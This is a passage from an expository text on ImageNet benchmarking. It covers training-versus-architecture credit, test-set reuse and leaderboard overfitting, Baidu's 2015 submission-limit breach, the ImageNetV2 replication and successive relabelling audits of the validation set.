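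Bello and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Google on ResNet-200, a deeper ResNet. Better training raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture, one of them the component from SENet, raised it further to 83.4%. Training therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

They added the changes one at a time, and the order affected how much each appeared to contribute. Increasing the number of passes through the data from 90 to 350 at first lowered accuracy by half a point, because the network began to memorise its training images. The extra passes helped only after they had added other measures against memorising. The largest single gain, 1.5 points, came from weakening weight decay, a constant pull on the network's parameters towards zero. In a network without those other measures, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

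Both papers weaken earlier claims for new architectures. Researchers typically trained their own design with the latest methods and compared it with a published score for an old one. Published scores for ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, so a new network of similar size that scored 79.5% could look more than four points better or no better at all, depending on which paper its developers cited.

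The old scores are still used. *MAPS* (2026), a study of how vision models respond to controlled changes in a scene, uses the older PyTorch networks and lists ResNet-50 at 76.13% and the slightly larger ConvNeXt-Tiny at 82.52%. With the retrained ResNet-50, the gap would shrink from 6.4 points to 2.1. The study isn't meant to rank architectures, so this doesn't affect its purpose, but its list would mislead anyone who read it as a ranking.

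AlexNet scores 56.52% on the same list, though it has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50. Better training would presumably raise AlexNet's score too, but it is unlikely to add 20 points. Architecture probably mattered a great deal between 2012 and 2015 and much less afterwards.

### Misplaced credit and real progress

One can still regard the rise from 81% to 91% as progress. The retrained ResNet-50 makes 18% fewer errors on the validation images than PyTorch's pretrained version and runs just as fast. A larger network with the same accuracy would need more computation for every image. The new procedures were also useful beyond ImageNet. Bello and colleagues used theirs to train a network that recognises actions in video, raising its accuracy from 73.4% to 77.4%.

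In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how much of the improvement on ImageNet came from better methods. They fitted a statistical model to published results and divided the gains among computation, data and algorithms, with algorithms covering both architecture and training procedure. They divided the gains using Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This addresses the difficulty Bello and colleagues had with weight decay, but only for broad categories.

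*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that algorithms had mattered about as much as computation. It estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the earlier paper's ranges for each factor's share of the progress as 25–70% for algorithms, 30–55% for computation and 10–30% for data. Those ranges are too wide to show which factor contributed most, but they leave little doubt that methods improved. Many papers mistakenly credited the architecture with gains that came from the training procedure.

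Gains from scale are harder to interpret. A laboratory that raises its score by using more private images has usefully shown that more data helps, but it hasn't shown that its method is better. A separate question is whether any of these gains hold up on new photographs or with corrected labels.

By 2023 the standard score had also become a poor way to detect better methods. Chen and colleagues set their record by replacing the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training, with Lion, which they had found by an automated search through possible programs. When they trained the same network, BASIC-L, with Lion instead of the old optimizer, its fine-tuned accuracy rose from 90.9% to 91.1%, a gain that could be mistaken for noise, while its zero-shot accuracy on the same images rose from 85.7% to 88.3%.

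## The 2019 rebuilding of the ImageNet test set

Researchers spent years choosing between models on the same ImageNet photographs, so luck may have inflated the best scores. In 2019, four researchers at Berkeley tried to measure this effect by collecting new photographs with the original method and running existing models on them.

### How much luck can add

Suppose a test has n questions with two possible answers each, and k contestants answer every question by tossing a coin. Each can expect a score of 50%, but the luckiest will do better. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that a given contestant beats 50% by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k contestants does so is at most k times that. This limit drops below 1 once ε exceeds

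√( ln k / (2n) )

which is roughly the margin by which the best of k useless classifiers beats chance. For 1,000 contestants and 10,000 questions, it comes to 1.9 points. A million contestants would raise it only to 2.6 points, because the logarithm grows so slowly. Short tests are much more vulnerable. On 100 questions, the best of 1,000 coin-tossers could score nearly 70%.

The formula assumes that the contestants choose their answers before they see any scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes what a team can do if it sees each score before submitting again. The team submits many sets of random answers and discards those that score below 50%. It then answers each question by majority vote among the remaining sets. Each remaining set is right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote combines these small advantages. The excess over 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n), without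 the logarithm. By a rough calculation for 10,000 questions, 1,000 submissions would produce a final score of about 57%, and 100,000 would produce about 96%. The same method would score 50% on new questions, because the team has learned only the answers to this test.

A team that tries hundreds of small changes and combines all those that slightly raised the validation score is doing a milder version of submitting random answers, which no serious laboratory does.

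In Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the server compares each submission with the team's previous best. It reports the new score only if it is better by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. The team can't tell which of its failed submissions were slightly lucky, so it can't combine them to raise its score. For k submissions, however they are chosen, and a test set of n examples, the error in the reported best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). In a practical version, the server sets the margin itself, using the standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

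Blum and Hardt simulated the majority-vote attack on a test with 4,000 hidden labels. The attack badly distorted a leaderboard like Kaggle's at the time, which reported every score to five decimal places, but had little effect on the Ladder. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, so honest contestants would have lost very little.

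The guarantee weakens if one team can enter under multiple accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

The ImageNet organisers faced this problem in the same year and barred Baidu as a result. Their limit of two submissions a week allowed a team about 48 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. On 2 June 2015, the organisers announced that Baidu's team had made at least 200 in that period from at least 30 accounts, including more than 40 in five days in March.

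The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record top-5 error of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8%. The team apologised in a note in its research paper, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge*. The blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes the team's defence that the submission limit applied to each person, so the paper's five authors could have submitted about 260 times. The post calls this argument fairly weak, since such a rule would favour whoever could gather the most collaborators, and adds that Baidu had submitted more often than all the other teams combined.

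Nobody outside Baidu can say how much the extra submissions helped. On 100,000 images, a measured error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good, unrelated systems would therefore appear about 0.2 points better than it was, which is close to Baidu's lead over Google. Baidu's entries were presumably variants of a few networks, which would make the gain from luck smaller, but the team could also use each score in preparing the next entry, which would make it larger.

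### Collecting the photographs again

The submission limit did not cover the validation images, on which most researchers tuned their models and reported their scores. This practice risks overfitting, which here means fitting the quirks of particular test images instead of patterns that hold for new ones. In a lecture also titled *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Schmidt quotes a textbook that counts keeping the test set out of model selection among the field's "golden rules". He also quotes a blogger who dismissed the record-chasing of the mid-2010s as "crowdsourced overfitting".

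In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), four Berkeley researchers, including Recht, Roelofs and Ludwig Schmidt, chose to rebuild the validation set because its labels were public and nearly all its images came from Flickr. They searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms of each of the 1,000 categories, as the ImageNet team had done. They looked mainly at photographs from the year after the 2012 dataset came out, in case the ImageNet team had already taken the best earlier ones. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and would then favour images that such models recognise. The searches yielded 208,145 candidate images.

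Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw 48 images at a time and marked those that contained a given category, following instructions similar to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who marked it as containing its category. It is high for a clear photograph of an African elephant and low for many images of "nail", which workers tended to confuse with fingernails.

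The researchers couldn't reuse the 2010 threshold for accepting an image because they couldn't hire the same workers again, so they mixed some of the original validation images into the grids and measured how often the new workers selected them. For each category, they sorted the original images into five bands by this selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that band.

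Finally, the researchers checked every image by eye before running any classifier. About half of their "great white shark" pictures, for example, showed models or statues, a higher share than in the original set, so they replaced some. The finished set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals.

### Lower scores in the same order

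Recht and colleagues tested dozens of published models, from AlexNet to the best networks of 2018, on the new images. They also tested their own classifier based on Fisher vectors, the leading method before AlexNet. The neural networks' top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
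| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the new one, roughly what the winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest scored on the contest's own images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though. PNASNet and NASNet-A swapped places at the top, but this means little because their scores on the new images are within a tenth of a point of each other.

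The neural networks lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For each point that a network gained on the original images, it gained about 1.1 points on the new ones. The 95% confidence interval for this slope is 1.07 to 1.19.

### What the slope says about overfitting

To see what could have caused the drop, let A be the accuracy a model would have on endless images from the original source, and A′ its accuracy on endless images from the new one. Then

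original score − new score = (original score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score)

The first bracket grows if researchers have overfitted their models to the original test images. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the two sources of images. The third is chance variation in which new images were drawn, which is unlikely to exceed one percentage point with 10,000 images. So nearly all of the drop in accuracy must come from overfitting or distribution shift.

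Separating these two causes requires comparing many models, and a decade of them is available. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have inflated their scores more. Suppose half of every point gained since AlexNet had come from fitting the validation images. Each point would then be worth only half a point on new images, and the line would have a slope of about 0.5. If the field had made no real progress, the line would be flat. The measured slope is above 1, whereas overfitting would have pushed it below 1.

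A slope above one is less impressive than it sounds, though, because models have more room to improve on harder images. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the error fell from 43.5% to 17.1% on the original images, a cut of 61%, and from 56.0% to 27.8% on the new ones, a cut of 50%. The newer network's relative advantage was therefore slightly smaller on the new images. The models' close fit to a single line is better evidence that tuning did not inflate some scores much more than others. If it had, the affected models would have dropped well below the line and changed places with their neighbours.

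Recht and colleagues sketch how such a line could arise without any overfitting. In their sketch, each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. A harder set of images then lowers every score predictably without changing the models' ranking. They offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but a curve of this type fits their data better than a straight line and also fits the Fisher vectors.

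The slope test could still miss overfitting if reuse had inflated every score by the same amount, because neither the models' order nor the slope would have changed. To check for this, the researchers set aside 250,000 training images in five groups of 50,000. For each group, they trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining images plus the validation set, then tested it on the group it hadn't seen. Top-5 accuracy was between 92.55% and 92.62% on all five groups, compared with 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. Nobody had used those groups as a test set before, yet they were no harder than the validation images. The check isn't perfect, since researchers also tune their settings to fit the training images well, but it should have revealed an inflation of several points.

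The team also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers had tuned their models even more heavily on it. Scores fell by 3 to 15 points, and each point gained on the original test set corresponded to an average gain of 1.69 points on the new one. Schmidt adds that other researchers reached similar conclusions with a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark that was by then more than 20 years old.

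### Were the new images harder than intended?

Distribution shift was therefore the more likely cause of the drop, and Recht and colleagues found that very small changes could produce such a shift. They built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using stricter rules for selecting images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
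| Match the original frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the selection rule moved the average score by 14 points. That is about the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks built to match it. A statement such as "this model recognises 83% of objects" therefore depends heavily on how strictly the photographs were filtered.

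In the first row, accuracy fell by almost 12 points even though the new images had a slightly higher selection frequency than the originals and so should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, trace most of the drop to noise in measuring selection frequency.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile is rigged to land heads, and every coin in the second is fair. Someone tosses each coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that happened to land heads every time. These coins have the same results as the rigged ones, but another ten tosses would expose the difference.

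Most of the Flickr candidates were poor pictures of their category, whereas the original validation images had passed a round of selection years earlier. A candidate accepted by eight out of ten workers is fairly likely to be a mediocre image that received a high score by chance. An original image with the same eight votes is more likely to be at least as good as its score indicates. Matching the two by votes therefore pairs good originals with worse replacements, even though the votes are not biased towards either set.

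Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. With n workers per image, a share

n / (n + α + β)

of the new set has the quality of the originals, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, ten workers bring the first share to 71% and forty workers to 91%. No finite number of workers brings it to 100%.

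Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again, showing each image to 40 workers, with old and new images side by side. The originals averaged 85.2% and the new images 80.7%, so the new set's small advantage had become a clear deficit. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the team paid more and hired only workers with a good record. To rule out these changes as the cause of the deficit, they went back to the Berkeley team's raw data and repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten. The accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

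Finally, the researchers estimated how models would have scored on new images that matched the originals. Weighting the images by the 40-worker frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because frequencies based on 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, they also fitted a statistical model of the underlying frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. That estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. The 5.7-point figure avoids those assumptions but is probably too high.

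The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the claim that later models gained more on new images than on old ones no longer has clear support. There is still evidence against heavy overfitting, which would have pushed the slope well below one, but mild overfitting would fit within the margin.

Engstrom and colleagues can't say what caused the remaining 3.6 points. Some of it could be overfitting, and some could be further bias in the comparison, since two groups of workers, perhaps with slightly different standards, have now accepted the original images and only one group has accepted the new ones. Both teams agree that networks do much worse on images that fewer people accept, but they disagree about what the drop of 11 to 14 points means. Recht and colleagues took it as a sign that networks can't cope with a faithful copy of their own test, while the later measurements suggest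 that the copy was harder than its makers intended.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Test set reuse did almost no damage on ImageNet, although the majority-vote attack shows how far it could in theory distort a leaderboard. One reason is that the models are so alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models from the Berkeley experiment in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. This happened on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

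Chance affects the scores of similar models in similar ways. If the validation set happens to contain unusually easy pictures of dogs, nearly every network benefits, so a laboratory that picks the best of a hundred similar networks gains less from chance than it would from a hundred unrelated ones. Even without accounting for this similarity, Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test about 257,000 models with an accuracy of 75.6% on the set's 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking the similarity of pairs into account raises that number about fourfold. Under a stronger assumption, that models all succeed on a shared set of easy images and err independently on the rest, it rises to around 100 million.

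These guarantees apply to models chosen in advance, but researchers choose theirs after seeing earlier results. A guarantee for adaptive choice has to cover every model a researcher might have tried if the scores had been different, so the larger numbers are less excessive than they look. Mania and colleagues regard model similarity as one of several explanations that probably work together. Blum and Hardt had suggested another, that researchers who care only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

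Kaggle contests offer a cleaner test of overfitting than a rebuilt dataset, because no one has to recreate the original data collection. Kaggle randomly splits each test set in two, shows contestants their scores on the public part during the contest, and uses the private part only for the final ranking. If contestants overfit to the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) examined 120 such contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000.

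In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores were almost always nearly equal. The exceptions had other faults. One contest hadn't split its data randomly, another had a public test set of 90 examples, and a third drew all its data from seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions, which were the most likely to be overfitted, Roelofs and colleagues found gaps too large to be due to chance, though these were typically below one percentage point. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, a fifth the size of ImageNet's validation set.

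The Kaggle result may not fully apply to ImageNet, because Kaggle contestants never see the test labels and compete for a limited time, while ImageNet researchers have had the validation labels for years. Even if it does, scores could still be inflated by up to a point. That is negligible next to the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet, but the latest ImageNet records differ by less than a point, and ImageNetV2 is too small to show whether gains of that size are real.

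## Relabelling ImageNet to find its highest meaningful score

The Berkeley team collected new photographs and labelled them using ImageNet's procedure. Other groups have instead relabelled the 50,000 original validation photographs, to find out how high a score can rise before further gains come only from matching incorrect labels.

### How the labels went wrong

The Mechanical Turk workers had checked each image against one suggested category and never saw the alternatives. Russakovsky and colleagues nevertheless called the contest's dataset "encouragingly clean" in 2014.

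When a photograph shows several objects, its label does not always name the most prominent one. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph labelled "picket fence" that has a groom, a suit and a gown in front of the fence.

Other categories overlap or mean the same thing. ImageNet has both "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that category show ordinary sunglasses, so a model has no visual basis for choosing between the two labels. "Laptop" and "notebook" have the same problem. The organisers meant to exclude any category that contained another, yet every African elephant with tusks also belongs under "tusker".

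Some ImageNet labels are wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Sometimes the mistake covers a whole category. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), an expert relabelled the images of four members of the weasel family. Only one of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and 80% showed domestic ferrets. All 50 images labelled "canoe" show kayaks. ImageNet has no kayak category, so a model has to label these kayaks "canoe" to score well on them.

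### What a perfect classifier would score

The effect on scores is easiest to see with one object per photograph. Let w be the share of labels that are wrong. Let a be the share of correctly labelled images on which a model gives the right answer, and h the share of wrongly labelled images on which it gives the same wrong answer as the label. Then

score = (1 − w) × a + w × h

A perfect classifier has a = 1 and h = 0, so it scores 1 − w, or 90% if 10% of the labels are wrong.

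Another model might recognise the object in only 97% of the correctly labelled images. It might also repeat 60% of the wrong labels, because its training images came from much the same procedure as the test images and it learned from them to put kayaks under "canoe" and ferrets under "black-footed ferret". This model would score 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 93.3%. It would beat the perfect classifier by more than three points, although it would be right about at most 91.3% of the images.

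Photographs with several objects lower the ceiling further. Suppose another 20% of the images show two equally prominent objects, and the label is an arbitrary choice between them. The perfect classifier will pick the other object half of the time, which brings its score down to 80%. A model can again score higher by learning which of the two objects tends to be the label in ImageNet.

### Multi-label scoring and the human comparison of 2020

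Researchers can remove the penalty for naming the "wrong" object by accepting every valid answer. Three members of Shankar's team reviewed the first guesses of 72 models on about 40,000 images, half from ImageNet's validation set and half from the ImageNetV2 project, and marked each of the 182,597 different predictions as correct or incorrect. About 18% of the validation images had more than one correct label. Multi-label accuracy is the share of images on which a model's first guess is any of the correct labels. It was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5. Top-5 accuracy is too generous because ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model can get credit for any turtle image by naming all five.

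The team then tested people under the same rule. The widely quoted human error rate of 5.1% came from one person with five guesses per image. In the new test, five people, all co-authors of the paper, each made one guess per image on 2,000 images. They trained for two months on other images, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. During the test they could look at 100 training images per category, and they spent a median of 26 seconds on each image.

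| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 75.7% | 72.8% |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 97.0% |

The best model, FixResNeXt, was trained on a billion Instagram images. It trailed the most accurate person by only slightly more than chance would explain, but even the least accurate person beat it on the 590 categories of inanimate objects. People made most of their mistakes on animals. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 images wrong, and 19 of those showed objects such as a cup or a nail.

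Three of the five people had reviewed the test images the year before, which could have helped them. The other two had never seen the images, but both scored above the best model.

People also scored within a point of their original accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the models in the comparison lost between 5 and 8 points. Engstrom and colleagues had found that the new images were harder than intended, but whatever made them harder for networks had little effect on people who had practised and could take their time.

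### ReaL labels and the shrinking gains

In the same year, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) relabelled the whole validation set to test whether recent progress was real. The team collected candidate labels from six varied models and kept the original label where all six agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five paid raters judged each candidate label as present, absent or doubtful. A statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to raters who made more errors. The resulting set, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images, for which the raters accepted no label. A model's ReaL accuracy is the share of images for which its first guess is among the accepted labels.

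Among the weaker half of the models tested, each point gained on the original labels came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. When one of the best models disagreed with the original label and the raters accepted only one of the two, they more often accepted the model's prediction.

The drop in the slope looks worse than it is, because ReaL scores start higher and have less room to rise. On the original labels, a standard ResNet-50 scored 76.0% and a combination of the three best models scored 89.0%, a 54% reduction in errors. On the ReaL labels, the scores were 82.5% and 91.2%, a 50% reduction.

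Beyer and colleagues also tested directly whether models had learned ImageNet's labelling habits. They imagined an "unbiased oracle" that always names a valid object but chooses at random when there are several. Most pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle would match the label "desktop computer" on only 29.9% of the images in that category. Noisy Student, the record holder of 2019, matched it on 71.1%. For "convertible", the figures were 73.0% for the oracle and 97.6% for Noisy Student.

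They concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such biases, but the comparison supports a weaker claim. Someone who searches for "desktop computer" will mostly find pictures in which the computer is the main subject, so a model that labels the main subject will beat a random choice without having learned anything specific to ImageNet. The effect also isn't confined to later models, since VGG-16, from 2014, already matched 60.0%. Synonyms are better evidence, because nothing in a picture distinguishes a "laptop" from a "notebook". Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP zero-shot, without training it on ImageNet's labels. It classified 36% of the "laptop" images as laptops and 45% as notebooks, which is close to guessing.

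### How many labels are wrong?

ReaL was meant to give better scores, while Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) set out to count label errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they examined ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. They used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels and asked five Mechanical Turk workers about each flagged example. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. It was 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

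Northcutt and colleagues used a program to flag 5,440 ImageNet images, and workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of them, about 6% of the validation set. In 597 of those, the workers saw both the original object and the suggested one, so the label was incomplete rather than wrong. Experts who spent over a minute on each image, compared with the workers' five seconds, also found problems in 16% of the images that the program had not flagged, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate nearer 20%. More than half of the problems in unflagged images were missing second labels. Leaving those out, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of the validation labels name something that is not in the picture.

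Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the full set, but largely reversed it on the mislabelled images alone. There, NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks reproduce systematic labelling errors more faithfully than small ones. That may be true, but the suggested corrections came from the predictions of a ResNet-50, which itself rose from 20th to second. The test therefore favours networks that make similar predictions to ResNet-50, and ResNet-18 belongs to the same family.

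### Every remaining mistake of two top models

By 2022 the best networks made so few apparent mistakes that people could review all of them. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, on the 20,000 validation images for which Shankar's team had multi-label annotations. According to those annotations, 676 of its answers were wrong.

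In "When Does Dough Become a Bagel?", a panel of five reviewed the 676 answers that had been scored as mistakes. The title refers to a picture labelled "dough" that the model called a bagel. In another case, the model answered "taxi" for a yellow car without any sign on it. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up taxis in that city, found the same car model and accepted the answer. Of the 676 answers, 298 were correct or undecidable, or had a faulty label. The remaining 378 mistakes put the model's multi-label accuracy at 97.9%.

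The panel rated a mistake as major if anyone who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. About 40% of the 378 mistakes were major, affecting fewer than 1% of the images. The rest were minor, often confusions between similar breeds or species, and even trained people might dispute some of them.

They repeated the review for Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned networks. Its top-1 accuracy of 90.9% was only 1.4 points higher than ViT-3B's, but it made 249 confirmed mistakes, a third fewer than ViT-3B, and 36% of them were major. This is the best evidence that gains near the top of the leaderboard were real. Greedy Soups also beat the most accurate person from 2020, 98.6% to 97.4%, though that person did slightly better on objects, 99.0% to 98.8%.

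The panel reviewed only answers that counted as wrong under the annotations. If a model wrongly called a ferret a black-footed ferret and the annotations listed that label as correct, nobody checked it, so the corrections could only raise scores.

Vasudevan and colleagues proposed that future models should report their results on ImageNet-M, a set of 68 of the major mistakes on which a good model should reach 100%. They chose images that at least three of four strong models got wrong. A fine-tuned CoCa, which shared the top of the leaderboard at the time, got 42 of them right, and most networks from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25. The experts had checked each image, which matters because a good model will also fail on images with wrong labels, so a test built from failures tends to collect them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard,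 a much larger test built from images on which models fail, have a wrong label.

### The complete relabelling of 2026

The earlier auditors had mostly judged answers that models proposed, but Volkov and colleagues annotated all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Seven trained annotators worked through related categories together, looked at what the images in each category showed, and rewrote the definition where it did not fit them. They then drew a box around every listed object that stood out at first sight, with suggestions from AI models that they could accept or ignore.

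By their count, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and about 12% of the original labels are wrong. The wrong labels include those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier paper by the same group, relabelled images from 625 of the categories and found similar results. About 40% of those images needed several labels, and 5% had no valid one.

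The original label is valid for 43,964 of the 50,000 images, so the label ceiling is 87.9%. A classifier that made no mistakes, and always chose the labelled object when an image contained several, would get that score on the old labels. EVA-02, a leading vision transformer, scores 90.7%, which is above the ceiling.

EVA-02 matched 45,365 of the old labels. On the 43,964 images with a valid label, its predictions were valid 96.8% of the time, so it cannot have matched more than about 42,570 labels there. At least 2,790 of its matches, which account for 5.6 points of its score, must be with labels that the annotators rejected.

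A comparison with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, suggests that much of EVA-02's agreement with ImageNet's wrong labels comes from training on the dataset. EVA-02 scores 91.4% on the new labels and GPT-5.4 scores 77.6%. But on images with one valid label that differs from the old one, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%. On images where the annotators found no valid category, EVA-02 still gives the old label about 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 40%. Even GPT-5.4's rate is far above chance. Some of the rejected labels are probably defensible or easy mistakes to make, and GPT-5.4 may have seen ImageNet's labels in its training data.

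The new labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05. EVA-02 stayed in first place, but its lead over the runner-up, EfficientNet-L2, shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9.

### Labelling habits or real progress

Beyer and colleagues answered the question in their title with "Yes, and no". They thought the original labels were nearing the end of their usefulness, but that ImageNet could continue to measure progress with better ones. Later audits give some support to both conclusions.

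Late gains came partly from fitting labelling habits. EVA-02 scores above the ceiling of the 2026 labels, and its lead narrows once the labels change. But the models also improved. When Beyer and colleagues had raters look at the models' mistakes, clear mistakes became steadily rarer as accuracy rose, and Vasudevan's panel found a third fewer confirmed mistakes after a gain of 1.4 points. These results suggest that a higher top-1 score still usually meant a better classifier up to about 90%, but that the gain in points overstated the improvement.

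Cleaner labels have also helped in training. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels conflicted with a strong model's predictions, and trained the network to allow several labels per image. Combined with a long training run, these changes raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.9% to 78.5% on the old labels and from 81.6% to 84.1% on ReaL. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) reports gains from using a machine to assign several labels to each of the 1.28 million training images.

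It is harder to tell whether better labels can restore the benchmark, because the auditors disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one earlier study, but that the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the full set. The table uses the counts from Volkov and colleagues' comparison of their labels with earlier ones.

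| New labels | Images with several valid labels | Images whose original label is valid | EVA-02's score on the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues (20,000 images) | 18% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 15% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33% | 87.9% | 91.4% |

The middle column shows the label ceiling under each set of labels. EVA-02's 90.7% on the old labels is above two of the ceilings and well below the third, so the argument that it has learned ImageNet's mistakes depends on which labels one trusts. The ceiling for Beyer and colleagues is probably too low, because it counts as invalid every image for which their raters accepted no label. The ceiling for Shankar and colleagues is probably too high, because their reviewers judged whether each prediction was acceptable, and a prediction can be acceptable even if it names a small or borderline object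 that a viewer wouldn't notice. On the same 20,000 images, EVA-02 scores 96.3% with Shankar and colleagues' labels and 91.2% with the 2026 labels.

The 2026 labels aren't final either. The annotators were still checking them when the paper came out, and none was a wildlife expert, even though the weasels show how much that expertise matters. In an earlier trial on difficult images, when a language model's answer differed from theirs, they accepted or adopted it about half the time. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) relies mostly on such models, combining several to find wrong and missing labels in six test sets, including ImageNet. This is much cheaper, but Volkov and colleagues warn that models scored on labels from other models may score higher because they share the same biases.

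The last few ImageNet records were a tenth of a point apart, while the choice of labels changes a single model's score by five points. When scores are this close, a new score on either set of labels cannot show which of two models is better. To find out, someone has to look at the images on which the models differ, as Vasudevan's panel did.

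## Whether ImageNet gains carry over to other images and tasks

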